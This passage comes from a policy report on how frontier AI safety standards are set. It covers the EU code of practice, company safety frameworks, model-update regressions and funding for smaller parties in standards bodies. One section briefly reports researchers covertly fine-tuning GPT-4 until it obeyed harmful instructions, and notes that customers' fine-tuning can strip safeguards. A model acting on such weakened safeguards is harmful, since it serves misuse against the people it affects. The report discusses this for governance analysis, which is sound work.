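Manipulation is the best example in these texts of the neglect that critics describe. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would stop handling persuasion risks through its safety framework and would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations. The EU code, published three months later, made harmful manipulation one of its four mandatory risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of its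 framework under the code, includes manipulation as a category, most likely because the code requires it.

However, OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation like those it has for cyberattacks and weapons. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is sensible, since the effect of a propaganda campaign depends on who runs it and how many people it reaches, which a laboratory test can't fully reproduce. But it means that the risk OpenAI most clearly treats as arising in use also has the least definite rules.

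It probably mattered here that people outside the company wrote the code. But outside authorship has limits, since the same process made large-scale illegal discrimination an optional risk after Google and Microsoft asked for the change.

### What companies and universities study

Standards writers need research to draw on, and Strauss and colleagues tried to find out whether it exists. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. With the help of an AI model, they identified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability and sorted them by topic. Company research leaned towards alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and testing. Universities did most of the research on bias.

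A separate search for high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and false answers, found them in 4% of the companies' generative AI papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of the universities' (217 of 3,578). These totals cover all the generative AI papers, not just the 1,178 safety papers. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each received only its share of the credit.

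The figures support the view that this research is scarce, but they are weak evidence that corporate authorship is the cause. If the companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have published about 93 such papers in just over five years instead of 67. The pattern also varies by subject. About 0.6% of company papers matched the medical search terms, compared with 1.5% of university papers. The companies had the higher rate for false answers and coding errors, at 1.6% compared with 0.8%.

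Strauss and colleagues offer an explanation that would fit similar percentages. Companies hold the records of how people use their models but have commercial reasons not to publish bad news. University researchers would be freer to publish, but they rarely get the records. If that is right, hiring more academics to write a standard would not help much unless they also got those records.

The search was crude. Its medical terms were variants of "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients and diagnoses. It could also match papers that mention a hospital but have nothing to do with risk. Only 26% of the medical matches were among the papers classed as safety research.

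Research also differs from a standard, because a company can monitor its products closely, and write that into its policies, without publishing a paper about it. The study's data end before the EU code came out. The study is best read as evidence that anyone drafting a clause on a risk such as emotional dependence would have had little to cite, since Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to AI systems or relationships with them.

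### Whether the severe risks are covered well

Critics of corporate standards have given less scrutiny to the other half of the claim, that developers test well for severe misuse before release. This may be too generous to developers.

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 51%.

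The median score for analysing and evaluating risk, the part of the scoring closest to pre-release testing, was 17%. The best existing practices combined would score 28%, the lowest combined score of any part. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers outside their set categories. Such commitments might help a developer discover an unexpected problem in hospitals.

These scores measure what companies promise in writing, and companies may do more than they promise. The scoring involved judgement, and the benchmark is demanding, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their procedures. The criteria also concern catastrophic risks, so a company that devoted its framework to everyday failures would get little credit. Cohere's low score is therefore weak evidence of how well it protects the banks that buy its products. It does suggest that a smaller developer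 won't necessarily write a stronger framework than its larger rivals.

Some of the scores are already out of date. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, according to the change log it has kept since the first version (Anthropic, 2023). The company now publishes reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models, so it considers risk after release too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has a section on external review of those reports.

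### Products built on someone else's model

The most direct evidence about downstream products comes from the Center for American Progress, which recommended in February 2024 that developers do more to protect people who use their models through other companies' products. About six months later, it checked the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta and found that none of them had made the recommended changes. It then identified four of those changes as urgent.

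It argued that users of any product should be able to report problems to the company that made the model. ChatGPT users could do this easily, but users of Snapchat's My AI would have had to find a form on OpenAI's website. Google required apps in its Android store to include a reporting button, but Google's store, OpenAI and Microsoft did not require app owners to pass the reports on.

The Center also wanted safety filters to be on by default. All six developers offered filters, at least OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for free, but downstream companies could generally choose not to use them. Only Microsoft reviewed requests to weaken its abuse monitoring before granting them.

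Its other two requests concerned information. No developer published regular figures on how often people broke its rules, although OpenAI had released a report on influence operations. OpenAI and Anthropic provided instructions for using their filters, but none of the six developers covered responsible use in the quick-start guides that a busy programmer would read.

This review found that people who used a developer's own chatbot got filtering and a way to complain, while people who reached the same model through another company might get neither. Commercial pressure is a plausible explanation, since a developer's reputation suffers more when its own chatbot misbehaves, and business customers dislike restrictions. A more innocent explanation is that a filter that suits a public chatbot could block legitimate questions in a poison-control centre, and the centre is better placed than OpenAI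 to judge which questions are legitimate.

The review is more than two years old, and it covered published policies without testing any products. Since then, the EU code has addressed part of the first request. Signatories that have direct reporting channels must tell downstream companies and users about them. An app's owner can still keep complaints to itself unless another law requires a report.

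### The case for narrow standards

Defenders of frontier standards can accept most of this and still deny that it is a fault. In their view, the standards are deliberately limited to dangers that only the most advanced models pose, while medical, consumer and employment law covers how people use those models.

The independent chairs who wrote the EU chapter took roughly this position. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and they urged the European Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier. The chapter's introduction limits it to models, rather than the systems other companies build with them, and describes it as complementing other EU laws. OpenAI's policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) divides the subject similarly, with youth safety and deepfakes under separate headings from frontier model safety.

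This is a strong argument, and it should appeal especially to small developers. A frontier standard that covered every harmful use of AI would apply to far more companies, including many that could not afford to comply. The few people who know how to test for bioweapons risks would also have to spend time on questions that a hospital regulator could answer better. But the argument holds only if other rules exist and cover the uses that the frontier standard leaves out.

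In Europe, other rules largely cover the hospital tool, at least on paper. The AI Act holds the software firm responsible for its product. Article 73 of the Act separately requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). But the firm's main duties start only in August 2028, and the firm cannot repair the model. Other rules may therefore make a company responsible for a failure without giving it the means to prevent that failure.

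The documentation duties in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* are meant to help with this, but not every large developer has accepted them. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) reports that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must meet the Act's transparency duties by other means. A firm building on xAI's model still has a legal right to information, but xAI hasn't committed to the code's standard form or its 14-day limit.

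In the United States, the hospital has less to rely on. The federal model card rule comes closest to what it needs, but the health department has proposed dropping it. State laws on frontier AI do not fill the gap. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, the California, New York and Illinois laws require companies to publish frameworks and give some account of how they deal with catastrophic risks. These laws are about as narrow in scope as the frameworks.

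The AI Act does not list companion chatbots as such among its high-risk uses, although it bans some manipulative systems outright. In the United States, families of injured teenagers have sued, but lawsuits can only compensate them after the harm has occurred. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. This fits the narrow-by-design argument, which relies on specific laws for specific uses, but the law was passed only after deaths and lawsuits prompted it.

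Adapted models have the weakest safety protections. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that does ordinary fine-tuning rarely takes on a model provider's duties. If its product is not high-risk either, few of the Act's safety duties apply to it. The remaining protection is mostly the original developer's promise that its safeguards will withstand deliberate attempts to remove them. That promise doesn't cover a small company that accidentally weakens the safeguards by fine-tuning on harmless data. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could compare a model's safety before and after fine-tuning, but only as a promising direction for research.

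Copyright is a better case for the defenders. Strauss and colleagues counted nearly 30 copyright lawsuits against model developers by early 2025, so existing law already applies to these disputes. The EU code also has a chapter on copyright.

OpenAI does not think existing rules on use are sufficient, at least for cybersecurity. In October 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, it called on governments to require model developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. The company has an interest in spreading responsibility to others, but the proposal is reasonable because a developer cannot fix a customer's weak passwords. It would also give a rural clinic new legal duties in an area where the clinic has had almost no part in drafting standards.

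## What downstream companies know that frontier developers do not, and the reverse

A clinic's absence from the drafting matters most if the clinic knows something the drafters need. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) suggest that each organisation in the supply chain should take on the risk-management tasks for which it has enough information or ability to act constructively, or substantially more than others have. They wrote this about managing risks, but it is also a sensible guide to whom a committee should ask about each clause.

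### The parts of a frontier standard

| Part | What the frontier developer knows | What a deployer or small developer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | What its unreleased models can do | How much harm a failure or attack would do in a real workplace |
| Capability tests | How to run large tests, and past results | Realistic tasks, and which tests a small team can afford |
| Security of model weights | Who can reach the weights, and how it guards them | Little, unless it stores weights itself |
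| Safeguards | How it trained the model to refuse and set the filters | Legitimate requests that the filters block, and safeguards that fail after fine-tuning |
| Documentation for customers | Training data, known defects and internal test results | Which missing facts stop it from testing its own product |
| Notice of model changes | What it changed, when and why | How long retesting takes, and what broke |
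| Incident reporting | Whether other customers have reported the same thing | What happened, and to whom |

Frontier developers keep much of what they know private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists training data, safety problems that arose during development, and internal test results among the information outsiders often cannot see.

Only the frontier developer has tested the model, but setting a danger threshold also requires judging how severe and likely the harm would be. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five developers' frameworks with established risk-management standards. It found that the frameworks often leave out the reasons for choosing a threshold and often fail to explain how test results translate into the severity and likelihood of harm. Downstream companies can help judge the severity of some harms. A hospital,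 for example, knows how long it can treat patients with its computers down, which is relevant to a threshold for cyberattacks, though a bank couldn't help judge the severity of a new virus.

Frontier developers accept that they cannot test everything themselves. In comments to NIST, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote that some risks "can only be meaningfully evaluated at the application layer", meaning in the finished product. It added that tests for biological threats need virologists and other laboratory scientists, who may notice dangers that AI researchers would miss. Few downstream companies employ virologists, but security firms that build on frontier models employ people who investigate real attacks.

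A company that reaches a model through an API has almost nothing to contribute on the security of model weights. Firms that build on open models care more about whether developers may release weights. In July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud firms and open-source groups argued that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid dependence on one supplier, according to an updated version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025). A committee should hear that argument before it restricts releases, though it won't help anyone keep weights secure.

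Customers' needs have not produced good documentation so far. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counted governance-related keywords in the documents that accompany open models and found that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in those counts. Keyword counts are a crude measure, but there is no sign in them that developers write more about governance when more people depend on their models. The paper also describes a problem that only a downstream company would think to raise. If a developer trained its model partly on another model's output, the customer cannot tell where the model's refusal behavior came from.

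### A bank's agent after a model update

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent, built on a frontier developer's model, to handle 2,000 disputed card payments a week. The agent refunds the customer, refuses, or passes the case to staff. After the developer updates the model, the agent's mistakes fall from 100 a week to 80. It has corrected 70 old mistakes but introduced 50 new ones. Most of the new ones are refusals to refund elderly customers whom fraudsters tricked into paying, cases the old version passed to staff.

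Real updates can have this effect. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six model updates on six benchmarks and found that an update can raise average accuracy while causing errors on questions the older model answered correctly. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, predicted these errors on every task. The frontier developer would therefore have struggled to tell the bank which cases to watch.

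Only the bank can recognise the new refusals as mistakes, because it has the payment records, its policy on fraud victims and the customers' appeals. It also knows it did not change its instructions to the agent that week. Only the frontier developer knows whether it changed the weights, a safety filter or the way its servers handle requests, and whether other banks have complained.

Something similar happened at Anthropic in 2025, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*. On 5 August a bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Users soon complained of worse answers, but the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread traffic between servers greatly increased the number of misdirected requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected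 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Two other bugs overlapped with it.

Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users' specific examples helped the company isolate the causes, which no user could have found alone. The effect depended on where a customer bought the model. On Amazon's cloud service, the misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a bank using the model there might have noticed nothing.

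It happened again in 2026, this time in Anthropic's coding product rather than the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that told the model to write more briefly. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. Both accounts come from Anthropic, but in them the company admits that its own tests were not enough.

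A bank could catch some changes in a model's behavior before its customers do. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that deployers write down what a model must do in their product, test each kind of risk separately, and block any update that fails. For the bank, one group of tests would cover only fraud victims, so an improvement elsewhere could not hide a failure there. Chishti and colleagues tried the method by hand with 25 prompts on several Claude models. Database and login code stayed mostly stable, but tasks that required a strict output format often broke when the model changed.

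In one case, code from the same model passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect the provider made an unannounced change. But identical prompts gave varying results in their repeated runs, so the failure could also be due to chance. A bank would have the same trouble telling which it was.

Existing notice policies mainly cover the retirement of old models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records 91 days' notice for one model and 60 for another in late 2025. A customer can choose a name that always points to the newest model. OpenAI updated the model behind one such name, "chat-latest", on 7 October 2026, and recommends its GPT-6 models for business use instead. Choosing a fixed version would protect the bank from some unexpected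 changes, but Anthropic's server bugs affected customers who had not switched models.

A clause that used what both sides know might read:

> The provider shall give business customers 30 days' notice of any planned change to a model's weights, safeguards or default settings, and shall keep the old version available until then. Urgent security fixes are exempt. If a customer reports changed behaviour, with examples and the times of the requests, the provider shall state within five working days what it changed around those times and whether other customers have reported the same problem.

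The bank would supply the 30-day figure, since it knows how long it needs to retest the agent. The frontier developer would supply the list of changes and the exception for security fixes. The duty to answer reports matters because advance notice would not have helped in August 2025, when Anthropic did not know that its traffic change would make answers worse. Both sides would also have to agree on a report format that leaves out account holders' personal data.

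Bank supervisors have already addressed part of this problem for older kinds of model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to monitor whether a vendor's model remains accurate, even if they never see its code, data or methods. But the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new, so it does not cover the agent in this example. Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, warns in *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* that updates to models or third-party services can unintentionally change an AI system's behaviour. In the US, the Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* likewise says that banks and regulators need to understand what happens when a critical AI provider changes its model.

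### When the customer changes the model

Downstream developers can also create or amplify risk. One way, according to Williams and colleagues, is by removing or weakening safeguards, whether by accident, as in the fine-tuning experiment on harmless data, or on purpose. In another experiment, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API until it acted on harmful instructions.

The other way is to make the model more capable. A downstream developer can teach a model to use a search engine, or write software that lets it work through a long task in steps. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which most such techniques improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model that stays below a danger threshold in the frontier developer's tests could therefore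 cross it after a customer modifies it.

Williams and colleagues call confirmed cases of real harm "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that it may be hard to prove a modification caused a particular injury, and journalists seldom report whether anyone had modified the model. The experiments are good evidence that downstream developers can raise the risk, but they don't show how often they do.

Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and require frontier developers to consider likely modifications when they assess a model. If that proved insufficient, they would regulate a downstream developer only if the original model was already regulated and the developer had either knowingly and significantly altered the model's safeguards or had other reason to believe that its changes could create unacceptable risk. That developer would have to register and show that the risk remained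 acceptable or that it had taken effective measures to reduce it.

Williams and colleagues argue about who should have duties, but their argument also gives a reason to include downstream developers in writing the rules. The phrase "reason to believe" would be hard to apply without knowing what a ten-person firm can notice about a model it reaches only through an API. They also list possible duties, such as updating the model's documentation after a modification and reporting incidents to the frontier developer. Someone who fine-tunes models for a living could tell a committee which of these duties a small firm could perform.

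Downstream developers who help set safety standards would have a conflict of interest, as frontier developers already do, because they would be helping to write their own duties. A standards committee would also hear mostly from careful firms, since people who remove safeguards to commit crimes will not take part, and so it might underestimate the danger.

### The case for a small drafting group

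Most banks and clinics know nothing about engineering a virus, so their votes would not improve a test for bioweapons. Lack of expertise is a valid objection to their helping to set standards for severe-risk tests and the security of model weights. It doesn't justify excluding a bank from writing clauses on notice and incidents, where the bank often has facts that the frontier developer lacks.

Some of the material is also dangerous to share. A detailed test for biological weapons could show someone how to make them, and an account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. Barrett and colleagues would leave details such as security vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors or similar parties can see those details. A committee could likewise agree publicly that developers must run a test, and let a small vetted group write the questions. The objection would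 then apply only to those questions and a few security details, neither of which is needed for a clause on notice of changes.

Small developers may well use their seats to ask for weaker rules. But frontier developers have interests too, as their lobbying over the EU code showed, and deployers would often ask for stricter rules, as the hospitals did over model cards. The risk that small developers will seek weaker rules is a good reason to stop them from writing their own exemptions, but not to exclude them.

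The objection about speed is the hardest to answer, and Roberts and Ziosi provide the best evidence for it. They interviewed 50 people, including people who write formal standards, people at rival bodies such as industry consortia, and people in government and business who use standards. The interviews centred on standards for fairness in language models, which Roberts and Ziosi do not present as representative of all AI standards.

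The interviewees said small and medium-sized companies, civil society and the Global South were under-represented because taking part requires so much time and money. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Some absences have other causes. Interviewees described OpenAI as largely missing from formal standards work because it had no tradition of taking part and little incentive to learn.

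Some interviewees also said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work. Participants dropped out when they could not attend regularly, and their replacements reopened questions the group had nearly settled. An ISO standard already takes 18 to 36 months. In November 2025 OpenAI was directing some customers to a GPT-5.1 model, and less than a year later it was recommending GPT-6 models, so a detailed testing standard could be out of date before publication.

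Newcomers are not the only cause of delay. In the European committee, the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, which large companies had pushed for, delayed work by more than a year. Still, a drafting group of six will usually finish before a group of sixty, so the objection that newcomers slow the work holds wherever the technology changes faster than a committee can meet.

### Settled questions and new ones

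Roberts and Ziosi propose dividing the work between traditional standards bodies and faster-moving partners, such as MLCommons and the government AI institutes. The standards bodies should handle "trailing-edge" issues, meaning well-established problems for which they can set general rules and procedures. The partners should write the detailed technical specifications for "leading-edge" issues. For example, a formal standard might require a developer to test its model for a certain danger, and a consortium's benchmark would serve as the test.

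Traditional standards bodies such as ISO and IEC have fast-track procedures, but Roberts and Ziosi think these are still too slow for AI and allow less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to capture the resulting standards. Replacing these bodies, as happened with internet standards, has a different drawback, because companies needed common internet standards for their products to work together but have much less reason to agree on strict safety rules without outside pressure.

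This division, which rightly leaves tests for bioweapons to specialists, would suit deployers better than it first appears. Downstream companies know most about the parts of a frontier standard that cover notice of changes, customer documentation and incident reporting. Practice in these areas is fairly settled. Software companies have long numbered their versions and let customers test a new one before adopting it, and many industries report accidents. These parts also change slowly enough for a committee that meets a few times a year.

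But specifications can determine what a standard means in practice. A committee that includes hospitals and banks might require "adequate testing" after each model update, and a consortium might then define adequate testing as a benchmark with no medical records or payment disputes. According to Roberts and Ziosi, the newer bodies work more closely than the traditional ones with advanced AI companies. Deployers would therefore need both a seat on the committee and a way to propose test cases to the consortium.

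## Paying and assisting under-resourced parties to take part

A clinic that gets a seat on a standards committee still has to spare a member of staff to attend. Governments and standards bodies have tried to help with grants, plane tickets, fee waivers and free advice. The European Union's scheme is the most directly relevant to AI, because the organisations it pays already sit on the committee writing standards for the AI Act.

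### Four organisations on EU grants

The European Commission funds four organisations under the EU's main law on standardisation: Small Business Standards (SBS), ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and ETUC for workers. That law, *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), allows funding for the small-business organisation only if it is non-profit and non-governmental and has a mandate from small-business associations in at least two thirds of member states.

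EISMEA's *Support to organisations representing Small and Medium-sized Enterprises (SMEs) and societal stakeholders* (2026), the 2026 call for the grants, offered €5.8 million in total and invited only these four organisations to apply. The money supports their running costs and their contributions to EU standardisation policy. SBS also appoints experts to committees. In 2025 it had 75 experts covering 290 committees and working groups, or nearly four groups per expert, according to SBS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

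The four organisations can join any CEN or CENELEC technical body without applying. They are non-voting observers in technical committees, but they have the same rights as the other experts in the working groups that draft the text.

Their position is weaker at the international bodies. ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025) explains that they must apply separately to each ISO or IEC committee, whose members vote on whether to admit them. Once admitted, they can comment but not vote. This matters in Europe too, because about 34% of CEN's standards and 74% of CENELEC's originated at ISO or IEC. A consumer group may therefore have full drafting rights in a European working group that is mostly adopting a text written elsewhere.

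The grants are far smaller than what industry spends. The European Commission's *REFIT Scoreboard* cites an estimate by the European standards bodies that industry's experts alone cost more than €900 million a year. By that estimate, companies spend about €155 for every euro in the 2026 call. The call's €5.8 million would pay for fewer than a hundred part-time experts across all four organisations at the earlier example's rate of roughly €60,000 a year each, with nothing left for offices or staff.

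### What the EU's money has changed

SBS claims several successes in its annual report, and they are more specific than any that small software firms can point to in the EU code of practice.

In one case, SBS sent written comments on a revision of EN 13794, a standard for the breathing apparatus people use to escape from smoke or gas. It reports that "as a direct result" the drafters adjusted technical requirements, test methods and usability factors to suit small companies better. The revision was still under way, so these changes were to a draft.

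Another concerns windows and doors, for which the European Commission was preparing a standardisation request, the document that sets out what the standards bodies should write. SBS's expert got the draft to allow manufacturers to calculate some properties instead of physically testing everything, and to be more flexible about wind resistance. A small company that makes windows in many sizes could save a lot of money on tests. The expert took part while the scope was still open, a stage that small companies usually miss.

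The clearest case comes from ISO. Architects and builders exchange digital building plans in a format called IFC, and incompatible versions cost small firms disproportionately. SBS, which had no vote, published a paper on the problem in 2023. ISO later adopted a compatibility policy that, by SBS's account, builds directly on that paper. SBS's expert chaired the editorial committee that drafted the policy.

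These are SBS's own accounts, and SBS depends on grants, so it has reason to present its year favourably. None of the three cases changed the text of a finished European standard. But the accounts are plausible because they specify the document, the request and the result, and the ISO account also specifies the expert's role.

SBS also has its experts put their positions in writing as a routine part of attending committees. Since 2023 they have had to run a "compatibility test" on every draft that reaches public enquiry in their committees. The test scores how well a draft suits small companies, based partly on the cost of compliance and the clarity of the text. SBS counted 93 valid tests in 2025. A committee can ignore a poor score, so the count is evidence that the experts did the work but only weak evidence that it had any effect.

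The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) rated the regulation "moderately effective" at increasing participation by small companies and civil society. It added that many people consider these groups' real impact limited, and that the groups often lack the resources and skills to take part effectively. The supporting study, Bianchini and Gori's *Evaluation study of the regulation (EU) 1025/2012 on European standardisation* (2025), drew on documents, surveys, interviews, a public consultation and a workshop. Those methods are good for finding out whether participants feel heard, but less good for tracing whether their comments changed the text of a standard.

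The funded organisations mostly agree with the Commission. In *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024), the consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC distinguish access from effective participation and complain that committees often disregard civil society's views. They ask for more money and the right to chair technical committees.

ANEC's budget gives some idea of what happens when support shrinks. ANEC (2025) calculates that its EU funding was worth about €400,000 less in 2025 than in 2007, after inflation, although its work had expanded. It raised €1.4 million elsewhere from 2017 onwards, but says it has no alternative to EU financing. Consumers kept their formal rights throughout, but ANEC had less time to use them. It cannot follow ISO and IEC systematically, and it finds it difficult, "if not impossible", to keep up with multinationals in JTC 21, the European AI committee, while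 doing its other work.

### The 2026 revision

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one. It would give European and national standards bodies stronger duties to ensure that small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities participate effectively, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The Commission also wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, and to let other organisations do some of the technical work when a need is urgent or highly specialised.

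In a press release carried by EUbusiness as *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SBS and two allied small-business groups, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation, welcomed the proposal for broadly keeping the existing framework for participation. But they read it as limiting their role to standards that the Commission has requested. They also worry that new costs, such as making some standards free to read, will reduce the money available for experts.

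If they have read the proposal correctly, SBS could continue its work on the AI Act's high-risk standards, because the Commission requested those, but it might lose support for work on a frontier standard that companies started on their own at ISO. Small developers would need help most with the ISO standard, because no EU official would be checking the draft against a law.

SBS, SMEunited and EBC were still campaigning on 3 December, when they published their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which calls for stronger representation of small companies. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU have yet to agree on the regulation's text.

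### Plane tickets for food and fire officials

Two UN agencies, the FAO and the WHO, set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to write international food standards. These standards matter to poor countries because the World Trade Organization uses them as a benchmark in disputes over food safety rules. Every Codex member country can speak and vote, but for years many could not afford to send a delegate.

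In 2004, the Codex Trust Fund began using money from donor governments to pay delegates' travel costs. Poorer countries applied through their national Codex offices and chose their own delegates. The better-off recipients had to pay part of the costs and lost their eligibility sooner. The delegates had full rights from the start, so the funding let countries use votes they already had.

The fund paid for more than 2,000 trips over its twelve years, so its effect on attendance is easy to see, but its effect on written positions is less clear. A useful written comment on a pesticide limit requires laboratory results and consultation with farmers, which travel funding does not cover. Delegates from a ministry that had not done that work would have little to propose.

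A vote in July 2012 suggests that attendance alone can sometimes affect which standards are adopted. Codex members approved limits on residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 votes to 67. Two or three more delegations voting against the limits could have blocked them. But nobody can tell from the total whether delegates with funded travel decided the result, or which side the funding helped.

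Support for each country was temporary because its government was expected to start paying once it saw the benefits. Some governments did, while others sent fewer people. According to WHO (2025), evaluators reviewed the fund between June 2014 and February 2015, after ten and a half years of operation, partly to help decide what should follow it. Its successor, which started in 2016, mainly finances multi-year projects that help countries build their own Codex offices and prepare positions, apparently because the sponsors had decided that funding attendance was not enough.

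The US National Fire Protection Association has a narrower scheme, which reimburses part of the cost of attending committee meetings for officials who enforce its codes. These officials, such as fire marshals and electrical inspectors, know which clauses don't work on a building site, but many work for towns that won't pay for out-of-state travel. They apply for committee seats in the ordinary way, join in the interest category for enforcers and vote like any other member.

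Inspectors, like hospitals that deploy AI, have to work with standards that manufacturers know better than they do. The scheme makes it easier for inspectors to attend, but its effect on the codes is hard to isolate because inspectors may vote the same way as manufacturers. The scheme also would not have changed the outcome of the plastic conduit case, which the steel companies won outside the panel.

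Travel grants suit officials because a public employer keeps paying their salary. A ten-person company would gain less. In the earlier example, the company would still pay five sixths of the total cost even if the ticket were free.

### Free remote attendance at the IETF

The IETF charges no membership fee and holds no formal votes. Anyone can join its mailing lists, where working groups must confirm their decisions. It charges people to attend its three main meetings each year.

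When the pandemic moved those meetings online in 2020, the IETF introduced a fee for remote participants, with waivers for people who could not pay. Since 2023 its rules have required a free way to take part online. Someone at a small firm in Nairobi can therefore join a session, speak and follow up on the mailing list without paying the IETF.

An engineer at a small company could now also help choose the people who approve IETF standards without travelling to meetings. A nominating committee with ten voting members, drawn at random from volunteers, selects most of the IETF's leaders. One way to qualify for the draw is to have attended three of the last five meetings, and online attendance counts.

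The waiver doesn't reduce the time needed to take part, which is the larger burden. A participant in Asia may have to work through the night during a meeting in North America. Remote participants probably also miss some of the benefits that the start-ups in Waguespack and Fleming's study got from attending in person. Easier access should raise attendance, but there is no good evidence yet that it has changed who gets a draft published.

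Remote access is cheap enough that a body setting frontier AI standards has little excuse for refusing it. But remote access alone would mainly help people whose employers already let them work on standards during paid hours.

### A "critical friend" in the British energy market

Energy companies in Great Britain must follow industry codes, which are long, technical agreements on matters such as how to measure electricity use and who pays for it. Companies that have signed a code can propose changes to it. Large suppliers employ specialists to do this, but a new supplier may have nobody who has read the whole code.

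Under a code of practice dating from 2010, the organisations that run these codes, the code administrators, should act as a "critical friend" to the companies involved, especially small ones. If a small company asks, licence rules require the administrator, as far as is reasonably practicable, to help it understand the code, draft a proposal, find information about other proposals and take part in meetings. The industry pays for this help through the charges that fund the administrator.

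Suppose a small supplier thinks a deposit rule ties up too much of its cash. It calls the administrator, whose staff identify the clause that causes the problem, point out that a similar proposal failed two years ago, and help the supplier write a better one. A working group of industry experts then examines the proposal, a panel votes on a recommendation, and Ofgem, the energy regulator, decides on important changes. The supplier gets professional drafting help by making a few phone calls, but it still has to defend the proposal in front of competitors.

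In 2016, after a long investigation of the energy market, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that the way the codes were governed harmed competition. It found that companies had conflicting interests and little incentive to deliver changes that would help customers, and that Ofgem had too little influence over how proposals developed. One slow reform required suppliers to settle their accounts for larger business customers using half-hourly meter readings. A company proposed it in 2011, Ofgem approved it in October 2014, and the final deadline for moving customers over was April 2017.

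The CMA was judging the whole system, so its findings do not show that the critical friends did their job badly. Small companies might have fared worse without them. But six years of help with drafting had not removed the advantage of companies that could delay a proposal by repeatedly raising objections at meetings.

The CMA therefore recommended changing who had power over the codes, as well as offering help. It wanted the government to license the code administrators, and it wanted Ofgem to be able to set priorities, start changes itself and, in exceptional cases, take over a proposal. The Energy Act 2023 adopted much of this. Licensed code managers will take over many of the industry panels' decisions and follow the priorities Ofgem publishes each year. Companies will have a say through advisory forums. Ofgem is introducing the system in stages, so its effect on small companies is still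 unknown.

A small supplier may find it easier to persuade a neutral manager than a panel that includes its rivals. But large companies could get more of the manager's time, as model providers did with the chairs of the EU code of practice.

### The schemes side by side

The table applies the four tests of influence to each scheme.

| Scheme | Could join | Took part | Changed the text | Lasted in practice |
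|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU grants | Yes, without a vote | Yes, though each expert covers several groups | Some specific cases, on SBS's own account | Too early to tell for the 2025 cases |
| Codex Trust Fund | Already members, with a vote | Yes, on more than 2,000 trips | Possible in close votes, but unproven | Attendance depended on each government once funding stopped |
| Fire-code travel funding | Yes, with a vote | Easier for officials whose employers won't pay for travel | Hard to separate from other members' influence | States and cities adopt the codes, but the funding's share is unknown |
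| IETF waivers and remote access | Anyone, with no formal votes | Cheaper, though time still costs money | No clear evidence | No clear evidence |
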